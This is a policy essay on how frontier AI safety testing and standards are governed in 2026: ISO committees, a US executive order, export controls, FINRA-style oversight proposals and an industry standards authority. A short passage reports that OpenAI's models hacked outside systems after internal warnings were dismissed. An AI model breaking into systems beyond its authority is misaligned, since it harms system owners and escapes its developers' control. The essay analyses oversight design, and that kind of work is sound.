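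NIST published its own draft between the meeting and the first of these texts. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that the early consensus reflected many of the American centre's efforts. The July guidance took its main design principles from the NIST draft, namely that results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and their cost should be controlled. Whoever brings a usable draft to such a meeting has a considerable advantage, as authors do at the IETF, and Kenya did not have one, although it has the same formal standing in the network as the United States.

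American officials also described their participation as a way to "counter authoritarian influence". An evaluation method isn't obviously better or worse because of its author's nationality, and this language may make the network's advice harder to promote outside its membership. However, the July guidance is plain technical advice, and a tester in Brazil could use it without encountering the politics.

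### ISO and IEC, where countries vote

Countries vote on AI standards in the joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), known as SC 42. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. China's body is a government agency, while Britain's and America's are private organisations, so a government that wants the British or American vote has to persuade a national committee that includes companies.

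A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the only voters were 40 participating countries, it would take eleven votes against to stop a draft. No single government can block a draft the way each can block consensus advice in ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee.

The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can be certified by showing that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps records. Its models do not have to pass a test for dangerous abilities. The committee that wrote it has also begun a series on testing AI systems. A report commissioned by NIST lists testing methods among the areas that urgently need standards.

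This committee usually takes about three years to write a standard, and a hacking benchmark may become too easy for the best models well before then. The committee is therefore better suited to standardizing terms and general procedures than particular tasks or thresholds. However, its texts have a legal weight that the network's guidance probably lacks, because members of the World Trade Organization must normally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. CAISI's tasks include helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", which suggests that the U.S. government values votes in the committee.

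### The executive order of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not create a licensing requirement.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define publicly. The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get it before the general public.

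The director of the NSA sets the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch a mistake, and that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess. However, a 30-day window leaves little time for an extra assessor.

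There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since developers could train a model to do well on published tasks or tune it to score just below a published threshold. But many cryptographers still distrust the NSA because of Dual EC, and in that case outsiders could at least read the standard and find the flaw. People without a clearance can't examine the AI benchmark in the same way.

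The administration had also not published the framework that carries out the order. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the framework was complete by 3 August, and the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. On 10 September, CBS News reported that it was still unpublished. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were refusing to release details. The public therefore cannot find out whether a developer may challenge a finding, or what happens if the NSA and the developer disagree.

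The NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not identify the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from certain foreign users, but an online model has customers in many countries, so a restriction can disrupt the whole service.

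OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice, despite the executive order's disclaimer.

The government's actions in 2026 left companies with very different amounts of choice.

| Government action | What the company had to do |
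|---|---|
| CAISSI recommends a fix | Nothing |
| The executive order's framework asks for early access | Nothing, though refusing might have consequences |
| The government asks for a limited release | Nothing formally, but OpenAI agreed |
| The Commerce Department issues an export-control order | Comply |

CAISSI's work on its own is still advice. The US government's position is harder to call advisory, because the department that houses CAISSI also issued the order to Anthropic. Whether or not a CAISSI test influenced that order, a developer that receives a recommendation from one part of the department has to consider what another part might do.

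The United States has a stronger position over frontier AI developers than it had over ICANN, where it never used its power to refuse a change. The Commerce Department used export controls against a frontier developer the same month the president signed an order describing cooperation as voluntary.

Even so, an export order is a clumsy way to influence a test. Commerce can take a model off the market, but the order does not settle which hacking tasks are fair or how many attempts a model should get. The government could require the company to accept a particular test or fix before it lifts the order, which might be very effective if the company wants its product back on the market. But the two sides would then be negotiating technical details under pressure and in private, which is a poor way to find out whether the government's test is any good.

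The prospect of an order may nevertheless be the main reason a voluntary framework works. A wait of up to 30 days before launch can take more days than Anthropic lost in June, but a company can plan for it, and no customer loses a model already in use.

### Skill, access and who can withdraw them

The optimistic view of government testing is that an institute does not need a veto if its testing is good enough. OpenAI listened to the American centre about ChatGPT Agent because the centre had found a working attack. Governments also know things that companies cannot easily learn. In 2025, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons worked with Anthropic on a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear technology. Anthropic would have struggled to write realistic test questions for the filter on its own. An institute's influence can also last beyond a single test, because evaluators who use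 UK AISI's Inspect software adopt some of the institute's practices.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a developer can stop cooperating. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not given UK AISI access to models before release, several months after they had supported the idea at the Bletchley Park summit. A company can also limit testing without refusing outright, by offering a few days instead of a few weeks, supplying only the version with safeguards on, or sharing the model after the launch date is fixed. An institute that expects to ask for access again next year also has a reason to soften the criticism in its report.

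Some of this reluctance has a technical remedy. Developers worry about leaks of their models and methods, and testers don't want to hand over their questions. In March 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets one party analyse another's data without either party handing over its material. NIST hopes this will satisfy the developers' need for security and the evaluators' need for rigour. It would not help if a company prefers not to know what the tests would find.

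The government can also use its purchasing to press companies to accept tests. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies choose AI tools. A company that wants federal customers would then have a commercial reason to accept tests, just as it had one to offer HTTPS. This pressure applies only to models the government might buy, so a laboratory could keep its most capable system for internal use and never submit it.

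Withdrawing access has been much riskier for American companies since June. A developer that shut out CAISI would risk questions from the Commerce Department. UK AISI has no comparable order to support it and relies more on being useful to developers. Its access also depends on US policy, since an American export restriction could in principle keep an American model from a British government laboratory as well as from ordinary foreign customers.

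## Advice, supervision or neither: proposals for a frontier AI standards authority

A developer can refuse a government test today, though an American developer must consider how the Commerce Department would react. In 2026, companies, officials and outside experts proposed more settled arrangements. Most wanted common safety tests for frontier models, but they disagreed about what a government could do if it thought a test was too easy.

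Many of the proposals copy FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) dates his version to April. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal rules in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That version stalled, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an authority of their own. At the end of that month six companies signed a commitment at the White House. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law that would let the government block risky models.

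The table sorts these proposals by how much power they give the government. The third column uses an example in which a hacking test allows ten attempts at each task and officials want fifty. The number matters because a model that fails ten times may still succeed within fifty.

| Government's role | Proposal | What officials could do about the test | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
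| None | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Write to the authority | Launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| None after signing | Joint commitment between the White House and six companies | Appeal to the companies' promise | Signed on 29 September |
| Advice | OpenAI's June blueprint | Recommend fifty attempts | On paper, while OpenAI helps plan the private authority |
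| Supervision | Hassabis's plan and the administration's SEC version | Refuse to approve the test | Stalled inside the administration |
| Direct approval | Amodei's proposed legislation | Block the model | Needs an act of Congress |

### The companies' own authority

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead, without government oversight, with a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write common rules on pre-release tests and accident reporting, and set qualifications for the companies' auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies based the plan on FINRA, but left out the agency that supervises FINRA and have not explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

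According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, some members of the working group doubt that the US government's testing centre, then still called CAISI, has the resources for increasingly complex tests, and they want to add to the tests it runs. The group has not decided whether the authority should test models at all or how the two bodies would divide the work.

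The group has discussed several former officials for the top jobs, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre. The group had not approached everyone on the list. They would know how government officials think, and Christiano could carry ideas between the two bodies, but none of them would represent a government. Officials who wanted fifty attempts could try to persuade the board, but nobody would have to answer them, as is already the case at the Agentic AI Foundation.

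Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* shows that they were already talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. The White House even drafted an executive order. According to 李, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed a new regulator, the order stalled, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also mentions reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The administration therefore chose to have no role, at least for now.

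### A "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September, Trump published a document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

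The document is one page long and describes four layers of controls and auditing. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators are to assess the company, and an independent board committee is to review internal reports on the controls.

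Nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue businesses that deceive the public, might still act against a company that broke its promise. But Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the move towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions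 about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The commitment covers more companies than the planned authority, probably because it requires less of them. Zuckerberg and Huang had resisted a regulator, but they could sign the commitment because it created no new body and gave no official a right to object. It also relies heavily on companies' internal controls. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models hacked outside systems. A board committee might have caught the problem if the warnings had reached it.

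### OpenAI's blueprint: advice without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint would build on the government's testing centre, which OpenAI believes already has the core expertise. The centre would evaluate frontier models and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. This role is close to what it does now under its voluntary agreements.

The effect of such recommendations would depend on what the developer must do with them. If OpenAI only had to read them, a request for fifty attempts would be a suggestion. If it had to publish its reasons for refusing, as ICANN's Board must when it departs from advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), outside researchers could judge those reasons and the centre could cite them in later requests. A developer would have some grounds for objecting to publishing the full exchange, since a detailed argument about a hacking test could help people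 who want to use the model for hacking.

OpenAI has since asked for more than advice. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that frontier AI needs national and international standards. The company has also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under a public agency's supervision. US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker generally cannot leave FINRA and keep doing that business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for most of its work.

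FINRA's staff usually draft a new rule, which its board approves and files with the SEC. The SEC publishes the text for comment and normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, which can extend the process to 240 days. If the SEC misses its final deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Some changes, such as those to fees, take effect when FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, though Thomas notes that it rarely does.

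Approved rules have the force of law for members, and FINRA's examiners check whether firms follow them. A broker accused of cheating customers can settle or go before a hearing panel. The broker can appeal the panel's decision to FINRA's appeals council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC's position differs from the GAC's at almost every step.

| Question | GAC at ICANN | SEC over FINRA |
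|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | About 180 governments, acting together | One agency of one government |
| Can it stop a new rule? | No, but the Board needs ten of sixteen votes to reject consensus advice | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Can it create a rule? | No, it can only ask | Yes, after public notice and comment |
| Does it hear appeals from companies? | No | Yes, before the courts do |
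| Can it discipline the private body? | No, though it has one of five votes on removing directors | Yes, it can inspect and sanction FINRA |

The dispute in Bali over domain owners' details would have gone differently if an agency had supervised ICANN the way the SEC supervises FINRA. The agency could have told ICANN to require registrars to finish their checks before a name goes live, and written the rule itself if ICANN refused. It could have acted even if one of the 67 governments had objected or fewer than seven directors had taken its side. Registrars could have challenged the rule in court but not voted it down in a policy council.

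The SEC also has to justify itself more than the GAC does. It must explain why it rejects a rule, and a court can overturn its decision. The GAC must give a rationale for its advice, but a disappointed applicant for a domain ending brings its case against ICANN, not the governments.

### Supervision for frontier AI

Hassabis wanted an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that the funding should be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", so that the body could attract good engineers and pay for large-scale tests. He told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year. Google's June paper had already adopted the FINRA structure.

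Bloomberg reported in July that the administration's version was an independent regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was then reviewing it. Choosing the SEC as supervisor made some sense, since no agency knows more about overseeing private regulators. But Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An SEC official could tell whether the private body had followed its procedures, but would have to rely on someone else to judge whether fifty attempts were enough.

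Thomas would instead turn part of the government's testing centre into the supervisor. The staff who test models before release would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, but stay in the Commerce Department. The supervisor would approve the private body's rules and budget, hear appeals, and decide which developers have to join. For now, membership would cover anyone with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), a threshold only a handful of models exceed. Thomas admits that this measures size rather than danger, and wants the supervisor to replace it later with a test of ability.

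Thomas also tries to keep the private body from writing only the minimum, which supervision alone does not prevent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the private body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid to propose one on a particular subject, but by Thomas's account it cannot punish a poor response. The SEC can rewrite rules directly. Under his plan, the AI supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. If the supervisor asked for a hacking test with fifty attempts, the companies would have good reason to write a sensible one to avoid having the government's version imposed on them.

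A full version needs legislation, but Thomas suggests a smaller one that the president could start alone under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government organise voluntary agreements among companies. Developers would form a provisional body and submit its testing guidelines to the government's testing centre for approval. Federal agencies would then buy only from companies that followed the approved guidelines. Membership would be voluntary, so a company willing to lose federal customers could stay out.

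According to OpenAI, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of Hassabis's proposal. But the plan drops mandatory membership and federal approval of the authority's rules, which give FINRA its power. FINRA can bar a broker from the business, whereas a company expelled from the new authority could keep selling its model, though the expulsion might embarrass it.

### Amodei's case for blocking risky models

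Supervisors approve rules and normally leave the private body to apply them. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would not normally approve each model, just as the SEC does not approve each trade. Amodei, by contrast, wants the government to have power over particular models.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

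He mainly argues that the danger depends on developers' choices, such as what safeguards they build and whether they are willing "(or required)" to withhold a model when something looks wrong. Voluntary restraint is hard to keep up when a rival may not hold back too. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but it cannot make other developers wait.

Blocking training fairly is harder than blocking a release fairly, because the model does not yet exist to be tested. Officials would have to judge from the planned amount of computing, the previous model's abilities and the company's safeguards. A test on the previous model would then affect whether the next one could be trained, so the number of attempts in that test would matter even more.

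A government with this power does not have to write every test itself. American nuclear regulators require reactor builders to follow parts of a private engineering society's code for boilers and pressure vessels. Similarly, a private standards authority could write the hacking test for AI, and a government agency could decide which result should stop a model.

The proposal has had little support in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cool reception outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would use the rules against its competitors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which was circulating by mid-November, is another sign that some people want the government to set the standards itself. Under this framework,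 federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on the Department of Energy's levels for nuclear facilities and health officials' levels for laboratories that handle germs. Each level would require its own safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies to check them. Officials would decide both what counts as dangerous and what happens next, which would give them more control over the tests than Amodei's outline necessarily does.

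### Would the funders control it?

A body funded by the industry may be slow to criticise it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the companies should police themselves, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. 李 reports the doubts of a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft. This person thought that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about AI by founding another organisation.

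Supporters of industry funding reply that the government cannot easily pay for the work. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, so a staff of 200 would cost $200 million a year before any spending on tests. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by law, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share.

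Thomas also relies on the board. FINRA's has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he wants a similar majority of independent members. Each independent member would need approval from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. That should produce members whom companies respect, but it would also let companies keep out their critics. With ten industry governors, a candidate would need six of their votes, so five could block an appointment.

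FINRA's size weakens the comparison. Thomas expects companies to want rules enforced against their rivals, because each rule costs some firms more than others. This may work among 3,000 brokers, but each of three or four AI developers knows that a rival it reports can report it in return, so they may prefer to leave each other alone. Supervision is therefore more valuable in a small industry, because the agency can act when no member wants to.

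The supervisor can also misuse its position. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will be open to political pressure. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could change a rule, and require public comment, written reasons and review by the courts. Unlike an ordinary agency, the private board would still give developers some protection from an administration that wanted to punish a particular company.

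### Can a private body make law?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts do not let Congress hand lawmaking to a private group without government control. This is why the SEC oversees FINRA's rules. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a system in which coal producers proposed prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

The main recent test involves horse racing, for which Congress created a private authority in 2020 to write safety and anti-doping rules, with the Federal Trade Commission checking that they matched the statute. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the commission could not change the rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. The same court accepted the rulemaking in 2024 but still objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while other appeals courts upheld them.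 The Supreme Court sent the dispute back for reconsideration in 2025.

FINRA has also had trouble over enforcement. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington stopped it from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. The court thought shutting down a firm was too serious a step for a private body to take alone.

An AI authority could probably avoid these problems if its supervisor could edit every rule and enforce it directly, as Thomas proposes. The private body would still handle routine examinations and lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model. But serious sanctions would have to wait for the supervisor, so the system would lose some of the speed that made a private body attractive. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning does not have this constitutional problem, because its standards would bind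 only companies that chose to accept them.

### Competitors agreeing to hold back

The companies' private authority does have an antitrust problem. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree that none of them will release a model until it passes a common test, three competitors have agreed to limit what they sell. American courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against its harm to competition. Common methods for testing or reporting accidents are unlikely to cause much trouble, but an agreement to delay products is riskier.

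Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A 1988 case concerned a private fire safety association that had voted on whether to allow plastic electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and the plastic proposal lost by 394 to 390. The court ruled that a steel maker could be liable for packing the vote, even though the association's rules had been followed. Three AI companies might face a similar claim if they wrote a test that their own models passed and a competitor's failed.

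Congress could write an antitrust exemption for safety work into the law that creates the authority. Thomas also thinks the Defense Production Act could offer temporary protection, because it covers companies that act under a government-sponsored agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic. Government oversight therefore tends to reduce the antitrust risk but increase the constitutional risk, and the companies would need at least some oversight before they could safely agree to slow down together.

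### Countries and developers left out

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes the rules. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the private authority's first round of evaluations, so they avoid the cost for now. If their models later reach the threshold, they could have to meet standards they did not help write.

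Thomas would give foreign developers no vote, even though they would have to follow the rules to sell in the United States. He argues that their staff could not get clearance for sensitive hacking and biological tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not write. This is a fair reply for companies, but the proposal gives foreign governments no role. Kenya has the same seat on the GAC as the United States and can block consensus advice, but it would have no formal position under an American authority supervised by an American agency.

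According to Stan, the EU and 21 countries issued a joint statement in September asking for international oversight of the most advanced AI. Google's June paper proposed that each country test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals, which Thomas regards as the lasting solution. This would suit the United States, Britain and others with testing institutes. A country with no frontier developer would have to rely on somebody else's results, and it might reasonably want a say in how many attempts the test allowed.

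Open-weight models pose a different problem, because anyone can download and change them, and the original developer may have no reason to cooperate. Thomas proposes a public registry. The supervisor would test open models at public expense, American companies could deploy only those that passed, and each company would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. Cloud providers could not offer unregistered models. He accepts that no scheme would stop a determined individual from using a foreign model, but expects the registry to cover most business use.

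Thomas's levy on computing power would also raise the price of running open models, so the companies that deploy them would help pay for a private body where their largest competitors vote and they have no part. He would have the government supervisor, rather than the private body, write the rules for open models, so these companies would at least deal with an agency whose decisions they could challenge in court.

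## Does the internet experience carry over to frontier AI?

Someone who wants governments to advise a standards body for frontier AI could draw this argument from the internet's history:

1. Governments without a vote have shaped outcomes at internet bodies.
2. They did so through a duty to respond, their own expertise and outside leverage.
3. A body that writes safety standards for frontier AI could have the same features.
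4. So an advisory role could serve governments there.

The argument also assumes that these features would affect AI developers much as they affected ICANN and the IETF. It depends, too, on what "serve" means. A government that wants some influence over domain names can tolerate losing an argument about .xxx, but one that wants to keep criminals from using a model to break into hospitals must win almost every time, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

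### What governments achieved without a vote

Governments' advice on internet domains has had real but modest effects. It led to a stricter contract for .xxx and to delay and safeguards for .amazon, and it probably helped bring about the ban on private auction settlements. It probably didn't change who runs .africa. Advice alone didn't permanently keep a domain ending off the internet in any of these disputes.

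The largest effects came from states that could do more than advise. The United States set the terms of the 2016 transfer while it still held the IANA contract. European privacy law closed most of the WHOIS lookup service against the GAC's wishes.

Governments have influenced decisions through expertise alone and through leverage alone. The privacy law worked through leverage, without persuading anyone. Expertise was enough when OpenAI fixed the flaws that American testers found in ChatGPT Agent, since it had no duty to respond. A duty to respond seems weaker on its own. ICANN's Board satisfied that duty over .xxx by meeting with governments the day before it approved the domain. Over .africa and .amazon, directors accepted governments' advice without closely examining the reasons for it.

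The argument also leaves out ICANN's control of the root zone. A company can't open a new domain ending until ICANN agrees, so it depends on the decisions of ICANN's Board, which has to respond to governments. An AI developer, however, can release a model from its own servers without asking a standards body. Governments' advice to such a body matters only if developers have promised to follow the body's decisions, or if a law or a large customer makes them.

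### Could an AI body have the same features?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for private AI standards and suggest a "limited advisory role" for governments, modelled on the GAC. (Alexander Mueller is not Milton Mueller, who predicted trouble from the GAC's powers.) They think an open channel would make governments less likely to seek influence indirectly. But they give the idea only a few lines, and don't say whether the standards body would have to respond to governments' advice, though such a duty is easy to write into a charter.

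At this year's G7 meeting, AI companies proposed a common framework for setting standards, in which they would share oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept if they and civil society get a place in the process and the results are enforceable. Nobody has announced either condition for the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

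Governments have some of the expertise. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department access to their models before release, and that the testing office has fewer than 200 staff. Mueller and Yoo doubt that agencies can keep up, since companies pay some new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. This is a good objection to an agency that tries to regulate every use of AI, but a weaker one to an agency that tests a few models for a few dangerous abilities. The ChatGPT Agent flaws show that such testing can find problems the developer missed.

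Some governments also have more leverage over AI developers than they had over ICANN. The Commerce Department has already made Anthropic withdraw two models, and the European Commission can fine companies. But the threat of legislation works differently when companies are asking for laws themselves. OpenAI says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that it wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do.

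However, the companies want different laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that Anthropic's plan, unlike OpenAI's, lets the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests. OpenAI might therefore be more willing to accept government advice if it thinks Anthropic's version could become law.

The United States and the European Union have access to these features, and the United Kingdom has partial access. Kenya has no frontier developer and little influence over foreign ones, so it would depend almost entirely on the duty to respond.

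### Standards that cost money to follow

Most people remember the internet's standards as a success because nearly everyone adopted TCP/IP. Roberts and Ziosi explain in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* why AI safety is different. Companies adopt standards that let things connect, such as a common railway gauge, because a train that fits nobody else's track is useless. Standards that limit harm to third parties, such as pollution rules, cost a company money and mostly benefit others, so companies usually need a push from regulators, customers or their own reputation to follow them. Most AI standards are of this second kind, apart from some for connecting models to data and other systems.

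The internet has costly standards too, and Bucknall and colleagues describe several that have spread slowly. DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that the address it receives for a domain name is genuine, dates from 2005, but adoption is still below 10%. RPKI, which helps stop networks from hijacking one another's traffic, has only recently reached about 50%. In 2017, 17 years after the IETF published HTTPS, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default. All of these standards worked technically, but early adopters bore the cost and got little benefit until others followed.

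Browser warnings helped HTTPS spread because websites can't ignore the main browsers. It is hard to name a company with as much power over AI developers. Roberts and Ziosi discuss large buyers, such as big retailers, that make their suppliers get certified, but point out that AI models have customers in every sector and no single one dominates. A government could try to require certification from the AI developers it buys from.

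Mueller and Yoo accept that some AI standards only impose costs. For these, they rely on the threat of regulation, public anger at companies that choose weak standards, and ordinary liability law, under which following a recognised standard is some evidence that a company took reasonable care. Liability should work well when a faulty product injures its user, but less well when criminals use a model to help attack a hospital, because the hospital might never learn which model they used.

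The argument in Bali about domain owners' details is a closer parallel to AI safety than TCP/IP is. Checking those details earlier would cost registrars money and protect people who have never heard of them. Governments have a recognised seat and some evidence, but they still have no rule requiring earlier checks. In the disputes over .xxx, .africa and .amazon, only applicants took ICANN to arbitration. An AI board would probably face the same imbalance, since a developer would complain at once if the board held back its model, while the future victims of a model it let through wouldn't know to complain. That is a good reason to give governments a formal voice, and to make it stronger than the one they have at ICANN.

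### Few firms, rival states and short-lived models

Mueller and Yoo expect competing commercial interests to keep any one group from controlling a standards body. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build on the models want different things, and participants who dislike one body can leave for another. Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers did this in the 1990s, founding the World Wide Web Consortium because they were tired of slow debates at the IETF. But the planned frontier authority has three founders in the same business. If one left, the other two would have little reason to keep to strict rules, so each founder could push hard for weak rules by threatening to leave.

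The companies see this risk as well. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). The industry's small size also helps governments, because a testing institute can get to know five developers far better than any ministry can know every registrar.

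Rivalry between states may be easier to manage in AI than on the internet. The internet needs one root zone, whereas a developer can adapt an AI system to one country's rules without changing it elsewhere. Mueller and Yoo conclude that AI depends less on global agreement than the internet does. As an example of how rivalry can affect a private body, they cite a Wall Street Journal report that when a Huawei candidate stood for a leadership post at the mobile phone standards body 3GPP, representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to capture proof that they had voted for the candidate. A frontier AI body could avoid this by inviting only friendly states.

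It would then leave out countries that its decisions affect, since criminals can use a model released in California to attack a bank in Nairobi. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Sam Altman proposes an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to get others to comply. Smaller states' main reason to join would be to keep their access. On the GAC, by contrast, a government can object to what the United States wants without losing its domain names.

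Speed is the most familiar objection. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts and found that ISO standards take 18 to 36 months. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months just to feel comfortable taking part. Inviting more people had slowed the work further, because new members reopened questions that were nearly settled. OpenAI, among others, was largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should write general procedures for well-understood problems rather than "standardise the frontier", and should leave detailed test methods to faster groups such as industry consortia and government testing institutes.

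The study was about fairness in language models and doesn't claim to cover every AI issue. Fairness is an unusually hard subject for an international committee. One interviewee said that a common American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain. Countries disagree much less about whether a model can break into a server, so a hacking standard might be easier to agree on. The study's points about slowness and absent companies would still apply.

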